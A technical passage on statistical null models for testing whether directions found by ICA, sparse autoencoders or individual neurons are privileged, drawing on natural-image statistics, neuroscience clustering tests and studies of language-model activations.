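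In the fitted histograms, random filters already had roughly half the excess kurtosis of the ICA filters. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted curves proportional to $e^{-|y/c|^\alpha}$, where $c$ sets the scale. A Gaussian has $\alpha = 2$, and the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution has $\alpha = 1$ and an excess kurtosis of 3. After random whitening, the average $\alpha$ was 1.04 in colour and 1.01 in grey. For ICA it was 0.77 in colour and 0.84 in grey, which correspond to an excess kurtosis of about 6 and 5.

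The third criterion was the *rate–distortion curve*, which shows how many bits a code with rounded coefficients needs to reach a given squared error in the pixels. PCA needed up to one bit per component less than ICA for the same error. This result is weak evidence about privileged directions, because the error depends mainly on the geometry of the rounding, and PCA has an advantage there since its filters are perpendicular in pixel space. When Eichhorn and colleagues whitened both sets of outputs, so that the two sets differed only by a rotation, the curves for PCA and ICA were nearly the same.

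The 3 per cent could still be important. Most of the redundancy in images is plain correlation between neighbouring pixels, and the small remainder could contain what matters for seeing. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that higher-order correlations can be critical to an image's content. But when they generated artificial patches from the ICA model, these looked no more like natural patches than the ones from random whitening. They conclude that natural images do have substantial higher-order structure, and that linear edge filters capture it poorly.

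### The shuffling test

The log-loss comparison shows that ICA's model fits worse than the spherical one, but not which of its assumptions is to blame. Eichhorn and colleagues tested independence directly, in four steps:

1. Compute the ICA outputs for all patches and put them in a table, with one row per filter and one column per patch.
2. Shuffle each row separately. Every filter keeps exactly the same histogram, but its values no longer belong to the same patches as the values in the other rows. Any dependence between filters disappears.
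3. Convert the shuffled table to the coordinates of random whitening, which amounts to rotating it.
4. Compare the histograms in those coordinates with the ones from the real patches.

The histograms for the real and shuffled data differed sharply, so the ICA outputs were not independent. If they had been, the shuffle would have had no dependence to remove and the histograms would have agreed. With shuffled data, the projection onto a random direction is a sum of many independent variables, so its histogram was almost exactly Gaussian, with an entropy only about 0.001 bits below that of a Gaussian with the same variance. For real patches the difference was about 0.1 bits, close to the 0.104 bits for a Laplace distribution.

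The ICA outputs are strongly dependent. Random directions have heavy tails because large outputs tend to occur in the same patches, and the shuffle separates them. The shuffled data are also a null model, but for independence rather than spherical symmetry, since they keep only the ICA directions and their histograms. The mismatch between the real and shuffled data rules out independence but doesn't imply spherical symmetry, because outputs can depend on one another in many ways.

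### Radial Gaussianization

If the dependence comes from varying lengths, then correcting the lengths should remove it. This is the idea of *radial Gaussianization*, which Lyu and Simoncelli developed as a counterpart to ICA. After whitening a patch, they leave its direction alone and change its length from $r$ to

$$g(r) = F_\chi^{-1}\big(F_r(r)\big).$$

Here $F_r(r)$ is the share of patches with length at most $r$, and $F_\chi$ is the corresponding function for a standard Gaussian vector. For example, a patch of median length is rescaled to the median length of a Gaussian vector. If the whitened data are spherically symmetric, the rescaled patches follow a standard Gaussian distribution exactly, so their coordinates are independent.

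For data that are only partly spherical, Lyu and Simoncelli split the multi-information into three terms. With $u$ for the direction of a whitened vector $x$, and $D(p\,\|\,q)$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far $p$ is from $q$, they obtain

$$I(x) = D(p_r\,\|\,p_\chi) + E\!\left[\log\frac{p(u \mid r)}{U(u)}\right] - \sum_k D\big(p(x_k)\,\|\,G\big),$$

where $p_\chi$ is the density of a standard Gaussian vector's length, $U$ is the uniform density over directions and $G$ is the standard Gaussian. The first term measures how unusual the lengths are, and the second how unevenly the directions are distributed. Radial Gaussianization removes the first and cannot touch the second. A spherical null does the reverse. The last term depends on how non-Gaussian the individual coordinates are. Changing the lengths can make them more Gaussian, so that less gets subtracted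 and the total dependence rises.

In filtered photographs, radial Gaussianization removed nearly all the dependence between pixels fewer than 16 pixels apart. PCA removed about 20 per cent at small separations, and ICA removed no more than PCA. Pixels farther apart are nearly independent, and radial Gaussianization could make them more dependent. This fits the contrast explanation, because nearby pixels usually belong to the same smooth or busy region, while distant ones often do not.

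For larger blocks, Lyu and Simoncelli compared real data with a spherical null and an independent version, in which they drew each ICA output separately from its own histogram, as shuffling does. They measured kurtosis along at least 900,000 random directions for blocks from 3×3 to 15×15 pixels. The average kurtosis for real blocks was close to that of the spherical null at every size, and well above that of the independent version.

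Kurtosis varied more between directions in the real blocks than in the spherical null, where it varied only through sampling error. Lyu and Simoncelli conclude that image blocks are "not perfectly spherically symmetric". The advantage of radial Gaussianization also shrank as the blocks got larger. They mention preliminary evidence that ICA and sparse coding can still find oriented filters in images after radial Gaussianization, which would be surprising if only vector lengths mattered.

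Radial Gaussianization resembles *divisive normalization*, a standard model of visual neurons in which each response is divided by a measure of the activity around it, reducing the effect of contrast. On 5×5 blocks from one photograph, the best divisive normalization removed 0.174 bits of multi-information per coefficient, compared with 0.261 for radial Gaussianization.

### Filter shape does matter

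A comparison between ICA and a spherical model forces a choice between two extremes. ICA allows special directions but requires independence, and the spherical model allows dependence but no special directions. Fabian Sinz and Matthias Bethge, two of the three authors of the Eichhorn study, examined a family of models that contains the spherical one and also independent ones. Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *The Conjoint Effect of Divisive Normalization and Orientation Selectivity on Redundancy Reduction*, replaced the ordinary length with

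$$\|y\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

In an *Lp-spherical* model, the density depends only on the $L_p$ norm, $(\sum_i |x_i|^p)^{1/p}$. When $p = 2$, this is the ordinary length and the model is spherical. For any other $p$, the surfaces of equal density are not spheres, so rotating the data changes how well the model fits. When $p = 1$ in two dimensions, for example, they are diamonds with corners on the axes. For each $p$, exactly one distribution of the norm, up to scale, makes the coordinates independent. When $p = 2$, that distribution makes the model Gaussian. The choice of $p$ therefore sets how much the axes matter, while the distribution of the norm determines whether the coordinates are independent.

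Sinz and Bethge fitted these models to 15×15 pixel grey patches from the same collection of photographs. They used three rotations of the whitened data: the ICA rotation; symmetric whitening, whose filters are round spots instead of edges; and a rotation that mixed all the ICA outputs with equal weights and varying signs, to get as far from the ICA directions as possible. For each rotation they fitted one model with independent coordinates and one with a flexible length distribution, choosing the best $p$ each time. The table gives the redundancy each model removed, as a percentage of the best result (3.62 bits per component).

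| Rotation | Independent coordinates | Flexible lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix of ICA outputs | 91.0 | 98.6 |
| Symmetric whitening | 92.9 | 99.3 |
| ICA | 94.2 | 100 |

Getting the lengths right matters more than getting the directions right, since even the worst rotation with flexible lengths beats ICA with independent coordinates. But the ICA rotation is best in both columns, which could not happen if whitened patches were spherically symmetric. With flexible lengths, the gap between edge filters and round spots is only 0.7 per cent, but it is statistically significant across the ten pairs of training and test sets ($p \approx 6 \times 10^{-9}$ in a t-test).

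Sinz and Bethge describe the contribution of oriented filters as very limited. It is a small share of the total, but that share can mislead because whitening alone accounts for 91 of the 100 percentage points. With flexible lengths, moving from the even mix to ICA gains 0.051 bits per component, or about 11.5 bits for a patch of 225 pixels, which makes a typical patch nearly 3,000 times more probable under the model. The spherical model is the $p = 2$ member of the family, so its gap to the best model should be at least about this large.

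They also checked whether edge filters were still the best choice once the model had accounted for the lengths. Starting from a random rotation, they adjusted the filters to maximise the fit of the flexible model, and edge filters emerged again. These looked the same as ICA's filters and had a similar log-loss (1.684 bits per component, against 1.675 for ICA). On spherically symmetric data every rotation fits equally well, so a random start should lead to arbitrary filters. Arriving at edges instead is strong evidence that edges are special directions in natural images, even though they explain a small part of the sparsity.

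### A false null model can fit better than ICA

The spherical model had a higher likelihood than ICA in the Eichhorn result, but later results showed that it was still false. ICA scored lower because its independence assumption fails badly on images, and that failure reduces the likelihood, as would any error about the directions. The Eichhorn result therefore doesn't prove that ICA's directions are arbitrary.

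A spherical model can fit data better than an independent model even when the data have special axes and the independent model uses them. In an artificial example, let each of 49 coordinates be $\sqrt{v}\,s_i$, where the $s_i$ are independent Laplace variables with variance one and $v$ is a shared contrast with the same two values and probabilities as in the previous section's two-variance mixture. This construction makes the axes special, with excess kurtosis of 16.5 along each axis and an average of 7.3 over random directions. Suppose the independent model has the correct axes and the exact histogram of every coordinate, and the spherical model has the exact distribution of lengths. The independent model falls short of the true distribution by about 0.18 bits per coordinate, and the spherical model by about 0.10.

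A fairer test of directions holds the treatment of lengths fixed and measures whether adding directions improves the fit. Sinz and Bethge's column for flexible lengths comes close to this, and the edge filters perform best in it. Later image models fit lengths and directions together. For example, in *Density Modeling of Images Using a Generalized Normalization Transformation*, Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli (2015) divide each filter's output by a weighted measure of the activity of all the filters, and optimise the filters and weights jointly.

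## How is a rotation-invariant null model built and tested on activations?

The image studies could compare likelihoods because ICA and the spherical model each assign a probability density to every patch. A sparse autoencoder doesn't define a density, so to test one against the spherical baseline, a researcher has to generate artificial activations with no preferred direction, train a second autoencoder on them, and compare it with the one trained on real activations. The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on which properties the artificial activations share with the real ones.

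### Three null models

An isotropic Gaussian is the null model that shares the least with real activations, matching only their number of dimensions and total variance. A sparse code easily fits real activations better than samples from this null, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the top 20 principal components hold 70 per cent of a layer's variance. A dictionary with two latents per component, one for each sign, then explains 70 per cent of the variance with at most 20 latents active, whatever the shape of the distribution.

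A Gaussian with the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ as the real activations removes that advantage. Its variance usually differs between directions, so it is rotation-invariant only after whitening. It also does not reproduce how the lengths of the activation vectors vary, so the two-variance mixture from earlier would look sparser than this null even though the mixture has no special directions.

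The spherical null preserves the activations' covariance and also their lengths after whitening. If real activations still differ from it, the difference must come from the distribution of directions, including any tendency of long vectors to point differently from short ones.

### The surrogate algorithm

A surrogate is one artificial data set drawn from the null. For $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in $d$ dimensions, the spherical null takes four steps:

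1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and subtract it from every activation.
2. Decompose the covariance as $\Sigma = EDE^\top$, where the columns of $E$ are the principal directions and $D$ holds their variances. Whiten with $z_i = D^{-1/2}E^\top(x_i - \mu)$ and record the length $r_i = \|z_i\|$.
3. For every $i$, draw a new standard Gaussian vector $g_i$ and set $z_i^* = r_i\, g_i/\|g_i\|$.
4. Restore the covariance and mean with $x_i^* = \mu + ED^{1/2}z_i^*$.

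The squared lengths of the whitened activations average exactly $d$ if $\Sigma$ is estimated from the same sample with divisor $n$, so the null has the right mean and covariance in expectation. A single surrogate still deviates by chance. With 768 dimensions, a million samples and nearly constant lengths, its variance is off by 5 or 6 per cent in the most extreme directions, while the real whitened sample has variance exactly 1 in every direction. Whitening each surrogate again removes this mismatch and barely changes the lengths.

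Whitening divides the activations along each principal direction by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance along that direction. This magnifies noise when $\lambda$ is tiny, so *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) divides by $\sqrt{\lambda + \varepsilon}$ instead, with a small constant $\varepsilon$. In a surrogate, this constant can inflate the variance of weak directions. A direction with $\lambda = \varepsilon/9$ has a variance of only 0.1 after such whitening. Step 3 then spreads the variance evenly over all directions, so multiplying back by $\sqrt{\lambda+\varepsilon}$ would give the surrogate about ten times the real variance there. Multiplying back by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, with one common rescaling, preserves the real covariance.

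The alternative is to discard the weak directions from both the real and the artificial data. Sarawatula and Klindt found that whitening lowered the explained variance of their ReLU autoencoders from 0.813 to 0.772, and they suspect that the autoencoders used capacity on noisy directions, because whitening gives all directions equal weight. This also affects the null, because each whitened direction contributes one to the squared length on average. If 50 strong components carry 90 per cent of the variance in a 768-dimensional layer, they contribute only 6.5 per cent of the squared length after whitening. The length that the spherical null preserves would then come mostly from the weak directions. Discarding those directions fixes the problem, but the conclusion then applies only to the remaining subspace.

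Whitening activations with a mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ estimated from the same small sample can remove all variation in their lengths. If the whitened activations are the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $Z$, then $Z^\top Z = nI$. When $n = d+1$, the columns of $Z$ span everything perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so $ZZ^\top = nI - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. The diagonal entries of this matrix are the squared lengths, and they all equal $n - 1 = d$, so even heavy-tailed data would appear to have constant length. The effect is small when $n$ is far above $d$, but it is still safer to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ on one set of documents and measure lengths on another. Splitting by document matters because tokens from one text resemble each other.

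### The one-rotation trap

If we multiply all activations by the same random rotation $Q$ and retrain the autoencoder, it will do no worse, even if the activations consist entirely of real sparse features. This comparison therefore can't detect such features.

This follows from the symmetry of the SAE loss mentioned earlier. To prove it, take any autoencoder for the original activations and replace $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ by $QW_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ by $Qb_{\text{dec}}$. For the rotated activation $Qx$, the latents are

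$$\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top(Qx - Qb_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) = z,$$

exactly as before. The reconstruction is $QW_{\text{dec}}z + Qb_{\text{dec}} = Q\hat{x}$, and its error is $\|Qx - Q\hat{x}\| = \|x - \hat{x}\|$. The decoder's columns also keep their lengths. Every autoencoder for the original data therefore has a counterpart with the same loss on the rotated data, and applying $Q^\top$ leads back, so the lowest possible loss is the same for both. The best dictionary simply rotates with the data. Its latents are active on the same tokens at the same strengths, and anyone who labelled them by reading those tokens would write the same labels.

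Two actual training runs may still differ a little. Plain gradient descent from a rotated starting point follows the rotated path, but Adam scales each coordinate's update separately, and random initial weights add variation. These differences come from the training procedure, so they aren't evidence about the activations.

Whitening first does not get around the problem. The map

$$x \mapsto \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}Q\Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

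preserves the mean, the covariance and every whitened length, so its output passes all the checks one might run on a surrogate. But it is one linear map for the whole data set. If the centred activations are $As$ with independent sources $s$, the new ones are $MAs$, where $M = \Sigma^{1/2}Q\Sigma^{-1/2}$. ICA will recover the same sources with a different mixing matrix. An autoencoder trained without whitening may score somewhat differently, because $M$ stretches some errors and shrinks others, but all the sparse structure is still there.

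A rotation shared by all samples is a proper control for directions that are not refit after the rotation. Neurons are the main example. A researcher can compare the kurtosis along the neuron axes with the kurtosis along randomly rotated axes, which tests whether the neurons are oriented unusually relative to the data. Under this null, the data may still have special directions, as long as they are unrelated to the neurons.

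A null model for a learned dictionary needs a separate random rotation $Q_i$ for each sample. Rotating $z_i$ by a uniformly random $Q_i$ gives a vector of length $r_i$ in a uniformly random direction. Step 3 generates such a vector from $d$ random numbers, without building a rotation matrix. Suppose each activation is one of 768 perpendicular vectors of equal length. After one shared rotation, a dictionary of 768 directions can still reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent. After separate rotations, the vectors cover the sphere evenly, and any dictionary of that size explains less than 2 per cent of their squared length with one active latent.

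### What to measure

*Kurtosis* takes little compute and works for any list of directions. Its average over random directions is the same for the surrogates as for the real data, so the useful comparisons are how much it varies between directions and how high it is along directions found by a search. The search has to run on the surrogates too, with the final measurement on held-out data in both cases. The main drawback is that kurtosis is sensitive to outliers.

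The sparsity measure should not depend on scale. In a two-dimensional simulation, Sarawatula and Klindt scored dictionaries by the inverse of the mean absolute output. Without whitening, the sparsest dictionaries did not recover the true directions. A direction with little variance scores well on this measure just because its outputs are small. After whitening, the sparsest dictionaries were also the most accurate.

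*Held-out likelihood* suits ICA and other methods that define a density. If the data follow a spherical density $p$, no other density $q$ can have a higher expected log-likelihood on fresh samples, because $E_p[\log p - \log q] \geq 0$. If a model with special directions scores higher than the spherical model on held-out activations, that is therefore evidence against the null, provided the spherical model fits the distribution of activation lengths. Otherwise, the other model may score higher only because it fits the lengths better.

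For autoencoders, the natural measure to compare is *explained variance at equal sparsity*. The same penalty $\lambda$ can leave different numbers of latents active on real and artificial data, so the comparison needs either a curve over many penalties or a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents. Sarawatula and Klindt trained Top-K autoencoders with 80 active latents on a 768-dimensional layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 latents. On whitened activations from a spherical null, a trained autoencoder with the smaller dictionary will explain between about 10 and 84 per cent of the variance. The lower figure is 80/768, the share that 80 fixed perpendicular directions would explain. The upper figure is a ceiling, found by adding up the probabilities that each of the roughly $10^{218}$ sets of 80 latents available to the encoder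 fits a random vector well. This range is too wide to predict the null's result, so the null needs its own training run.

Explained variance is also a measure of compression, and compression and interpretability don't always improve together. In the ReLU experiments where whitening lowered explained variance, the accuracy of classifiers that read a single latent rose from 0.757 to 0.812. A dictionary could therefore do poorly against the null on explained variance and still contain more useful latents.

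### Agreement between runs

If directions are real, two independent fits should find the same ones. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, built a test of this kind for brain imaging, extending one that Hyvärinen had published in 2011. They run ICA separately on each person or recording session. Their null hypothesis is that whitening succeeded but ICA then returned a random rotation, so the estimated mixing matrix is

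$$\hat{A}_k = A_k U_k,$$

with $U_k$ uniformly distributed over all rotations. One rotation per data set is enough here because it replaces the output of ICA, and nothing gets refitted afterwards.

Under this null, the squared cosine similarity between a component from one session and a component from another follows a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-1)/2$ and mean $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of whitened dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a typical cosine is therefore about 0.036, and any cosine above about 0.19 is significant at the 5 per cent level after correcting for all $768^2$ pairs. Two directions with a cosine of 0.2 are still nearly perpendicular, so a significant similarity does not mean that two components are the same feature.

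Hyvärinen and Ramkumar compare the components themselves, which in their application are spatial patterns of brain activity. Because smooth patterns overlap by chance more than white noise does, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar replace $n$ with an effective dimension equal to 1 divided by the average squared similarity in the data. Rotating all the components does not change the sum of squared similarities, so the estimate needs no simulation. The same idea would suit two language models that read the same text, because their component activations can be compared token by token even though their activation spaces share no coordinates.

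Chance agreement is higher for large dictionaries because each latent has more candidates to match. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has an average cosine of about 0.14. Agreement is even weaker evidence when both fits use the same sample, because both searches may have found the same outlier, and they would agree for the same reason on null data. The two fits need to use separate samples, as in the brain-imaging test, or be compared with pairs of fits to surrogates.

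### From surrogates to a p-value

Choose a statistic $T$ for which larger values mean more structure, and compute it on the real activations. Then generate $B$ surrogates, repeat the whole analysis on each, and let $b$ be the number whose $T$ is at least as large as the real one. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

The p-value formula adds one to the numerator and denominator because, if the null is true, the real data set is just one more draw from it. Its value is then equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values, so it ranks first with probability $1/(B+1)$. (This is exact when the mean and covariance are known, and approximate when they are estimated.) Leaving out the ones can produce a p-value of zero, which no finite number of surrogates could justify. *Progressive promoter element combinations classify conserved orthogonal plant circadian gene expression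 modules* leaves them out, but its procedure is otherwise a good example to follow. It refits ICA to 1,000 randomised versions of a gene-expression data set and counts how often the reconstruction error is smaller than for the real one.

Any selection step must also be repeated on the surrogates. A researcher who trains five autoencoders on the real activations and reports the best must train five on every surrogate and keep the best. To judge thousands of latents individually, the researcher can record the largest value over all latents in each surrogate and compare every real latent with those maxima. This controls the chance of even one false discovery. Testing each latent separately and correcting for 16,384 tests at the 5 per cent level would require more than 300,000 surrogates.

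Suppose a researcher trains Top-K autoencoders with the same $k$ on two layers and on 19 surrogates of each layer, then measures explained variance on held-out data.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0.840 | 0.627 |
| Surrogates, average | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Surrogates, highest | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| p-value | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Effect size | 0.58 | 0.02 |

In both layers no surrogate reaches the real value, so $b = 0$ and $p = 1/20$. The effect size is the share of the variance left over by the null that the real dictionary manages to explain:

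$$\frac{EV_{\text{real}} - EV_{\text{null}}}{1 - EV_{\text{null}}}.$$

This ratio is $0.22/0.38$ for layer A and $0.007/0.38$ for layer B. The p-values are the same, but only layer A has much structure that the lengths and covariance don't account for.

### Why a large sample rejects any exact null

No trained network has exactly spherical activations, and with enough data any test that is sensitive to the deviation will detect it. Suppose a network's excess kurtosis along some fixed direction is 0.02 higher than the null predicts, which is far too little to matter. With roughly Gaussian data the standard error is $\sqrt{24/n}$, so the same deviation is 0.4 standard errors at 10,000 activations, which is too small to detect, but 4 at a million and 41 at a hundred million.

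A researcher can easily collect more activations by running more text through the model, so they can reject the spherical null almost at will. We therefore learn little from a significant difference from the null on a large data set, or from a failure to reject it on a small one.

The claim has to rest on the effect size, with an interval from resampling whole documents. It helps to state before running the test how large an effect would matter and in what unit. The choice of unit can change how large an effect looks, as in the image results, where edge filters removed only slightly more redundancy than other filters but made a typical patch far more probable. The obvious unit is share of variance for a dictionary meant to compress activations, and bits for a density model.

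### Precedents in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have debated similar questions for years, and some of their tests closely resemble the spherical null. In *Independent component analysis: recent advances*, Hyvärinen complained that researchers often report independent components without validating them, and asked whether pure noise could have produced such components.

Other tests concern single neurons. Does each neuron in a brain area belong to a distinct functional type, or does it carry an arbitrary mixture of the variables in a task? Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, designed tests to tell these apart in the rat parietal cortex, and found no categories. One of the tests, PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity), treats each neuron as a vector of its responses and measures the angles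 to its $k$ nearest neighbours. If neurons come in types, these angles should be smaller than in Gaussian data. The index is

$$\frac{\theta_{\text{random}} - \theta_{\text{data}}}{\theta_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $\theta$ is a median angle. It is near zero without clustering and approaches one when neurons of the same type are nearly identical.

*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reduces the responses of 2,380 cells to eight principal components, applies PAIRS, and compares the result with 10,000 Gaussian matrices. The index was between 0.67 and 0.70 for every $k$ from 2 to 39, so the angles between neighbouring neurons were about a third as large as those between neighbours in the Gaussian matrices. The index is an effect size, so adding cells does not automatically raise it the way it lowers a p-value.

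An isotropic reference is fair only if the data are white. When most of the variance lies along one axis, most vectors point close to that axis, so the angles are small even without clusters. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards at time of choice* whitens the responses first to avoid this. A later version of the test, ePAIRS ("elliptical" PAIRS), instead gives the Gaussian reference the same covariance as the data.

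Neither version preserves lengths, but this doesn't matter if neighbours are chosen by angle. In a spherical or elliptical distribution, multiplying a vector by a random length does not change its direction, so a Gaussian reference and one with the observed lengths would produce the same angles.

The points in PAIRS are neurons, while the points in the surrogate algorithm are inputs, but the two methods are connected. If $R$ is the response matrix, with one row for each of $N$ neurons, rotating the neuron axes replaces $R$ by $QR$, where $Q$ is the rotation matrix. Each new row is a weighted sum of all the old ones. When there are many neurons and none dominates, such a sum is approximately Gaussian with covariance $R^\top R/N$. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* uses this same reference distribution for ePAIRS. The test therefore checks, in effect, whether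 real neurons are more clustered than the axes of a randomly rotated basis would be.

The answers have varied. *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) argued for distinct neuron types in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues, 2022) described the time course of each neuron in a mouse frontal area with 26 numbers, and ePAIRS rejected the unclustered null with $p < 0.001$. With thousands of neurons, a p-value like that is weak evidence of strong clustering. The replication is better evidence, because Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues sorted the neurons of a second group of mice independently and found the same response profiles in similar proportions.

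Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, tested 43 regions of the mouse cortex. They sorted neurons into clusters, scored how well separated the clusters were, and did the same for Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Within individual regions, only primary sensory areas were more clustered than the null. This seems to conflict with the result of Yang and colleagues, but Posani and colleagues discarded the time courses that Yang and colleagues had sorted, by summarising each neuron as eight numbers, one per task variable, each summed over time. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the Zuckerman Institute's announcement of the study's publication in *Nature* in 2026, reports Posani's view that earlier results conflicted because researchers had studied different animals, brain regions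 and tasks.

All these nulls treat the points as separate draws, but neural recordings are smooth in time, and a smooth random process can look organised. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) built surrogates that preserve this smoothness, starting from a three-way table of times, neurons and experimental conditions. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes the method as finding the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the table's means and its covariances across times, with the option of also matching covariances across neurons and across conditions. Because only means and covariances are fixed, that distribution is Gaussian, so this is a more detailed version of the covariance-matched null. A language-model counterpart could preserve correlations between neighbouring tokens, which the spherical null destroys, but it would need an extra step to preserve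 the lengths of the activation vectors.

*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* uses these surrogates to test whether neural activity moves in loops over time (a different sense of "rotation") more than its smoothness and tuning would produce. The loops were significant in the full set of neurons, but not when the analysis used only as many neurons as there were muscle or movement signals to compare them with. The study therefore compared neurons with those signals by the strength of the looping rather than its significance, using 1,000 random subsets of neurons matched in size to the signals.

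## Do neurons stand out from rotated directions?

Neurons are the easiest directions to test for privilege because they aren't fitted to the activations, so a single random rotation of the whole layer is a valid null model. If neurons are ordinary directions, the rotated axes should look similar to them. Researchers have made this comparison since 2013, and the first two attempts had opposite results.

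### Image classifiers

Researchers usually find out what a unit in an image classifier responds to by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for something they have in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions. They ranked held-out images by $v^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the activation of a late layer for image $x$, and $v$ is either a coordinate axis or a random vector. With both handwritten digits and photographs, the top images for a random vector seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. They reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations", and suggested that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. They presented sets of images for readers to inspect, but did not score either kind of direction.

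David Bau and colleagues scored the comparison in *Network Dissection* (2017). They took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, in a version trained to recognise places. Each unit produces a map of activations over the image, and the test images came with labels for the objects, parts, materials and colours they contained. The procedure for each unit had four steps:

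1. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all image locations.
2. Mark the region above that threshold in every image.
3. For each labelled concept, divide the area that the concept and the marked region share by the area that at least one of them covers.
4. Count the unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues then multiplied the activations by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ and repeated the procedure on the 256 new axes, which matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons. They also rotated the layer only part of the way, using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the number of distinct concepts fell as $\alpha$ grew.

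The rotation removed no information. If the original network computes $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is everything up to this layer, then a network that computes $g(Q^\top r)$ from the rotated activations $r = Qf(x)$ gives exactly the same answers. Interpretable units are therefore not necessary for good classification, but AlexNet had many anyway. A longer paper from the same group, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in interpretability after rotation in both networks it tested. For most concepts, the best single unit was also a closer match than the best rotated direction.

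The 2013 and 2017 results are compatible, because looking at a handful of top images is a much weaker test. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 equally common classes of image with 1,000 roughly perpendicular vectors of equal length. The projections of these vectors onto a random direction behave like 1,000 draws from a Gaussian. The largest will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the second largest about 2.9, so the very top images will come from one class or a few and will seem to have a theme.

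The top 0.5 per cent of images, however, covers five whole classes in this example. A unit that responds to five breeds of dog will match the label "dog", but no label covers the five unrelated classes that a random direction will pick out. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the few images ranked highest along a random direction share a theme, and Bau and colleagues showed that few of those themes persist when lower-ranked images are included.

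Other differences may have contributed. Szegedy and colleagues studied late layers, whereas Bau and colleagues studied a convolutional one. Scoring directions against a fixed list of labels also misses any that track something nobody labelled.

The 80 per cent figure depends on the cut-off of 0.04, because a moderate drop in overlap can cause a large drop in the count. Some of the drop may also occur because a mixture of 256 units tends to reach its highest values where the whole activation vector is long, and those places need not contain any particular concept. The test shows that AlexNet's units are more selective than mixtures of them, but the size of the difference depends on the scoring.

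Even if neurons do better than a random rotation, other axes may do better still. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, which are one particular rotation of the neuron axes. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons on two quantitative measures, and people in a user study found them more interpretable. The components have an advantage because they are fitted to the activations, so the paper compares two candidate bases rather than testing neurons against a null model.

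### The residual stream and Adam

The layers in these image studies apply a nonlinearity to each unit, so there was an architectural reason for their axes to stand out. The residual stream of a transformer has no such reason, and yet Tim Dettmers and colleagues had found in 2022 that a few of its coordinates take extreme values in large language models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause, using a kurtosis test that differs from the one in the earlier sections. Instead of taking one direction and many inputs, it takes one activation vector and treats its $d$ coordinates as the sample:

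$$K(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2} = d\sum_i u_i^4, \qquad u = \frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

The length cancels, so variation in length cannot inflate this measure. Under the null model, a random rotation gives any fixed vector a uniformly random direction, for which the average of $u_i^4$ is $3/(d(d+2))$, as derived earlier. The expected value of $K$ is therefore $3d/(d+2)$, or 2.99 in 768 dimensions, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. This holds for any activations, however sparse or clustered.

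Trained transformers had values well above 3, so their coordinates differ from rotated ones. But a single large coordinate can produce a high value. Suppose one coordinate out of 768 holds 10 per cent of the squared length and the rest look Gaussian. The large coordinate contributes $768 \times 0.1^2 \approx 7.7$ and the others about 2.4, for a total of 10.1. If that coordinate is large on every token, it may carry no information about the input. The test can therefore show that the axes are privileged without giving any reason to think that each axis represents a feature.

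Elhage, Lasenby and Olah considered three possible causes of the heavy tails. One was *LayerNorm*, the rescaling step, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each one by its own learned constant. Both operations depend on the axes. When the researchers trained a model with a version of LayerNorm that treats all directions alike, the heavy tails remained.

Rounding was another possible cause, because computers store each coordinate with limited precision, so rounding errors also depend on the axes. To test this, the researchers placed fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. A network with these rotations can compute all the same functions as an ordinary one. It trained about as well, but its residual stream did not have the heavy tails, even though the computer still rounded every coordinate. The heavy tails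 therefore did not come from rounding, or from the network needing special axes to perform well.

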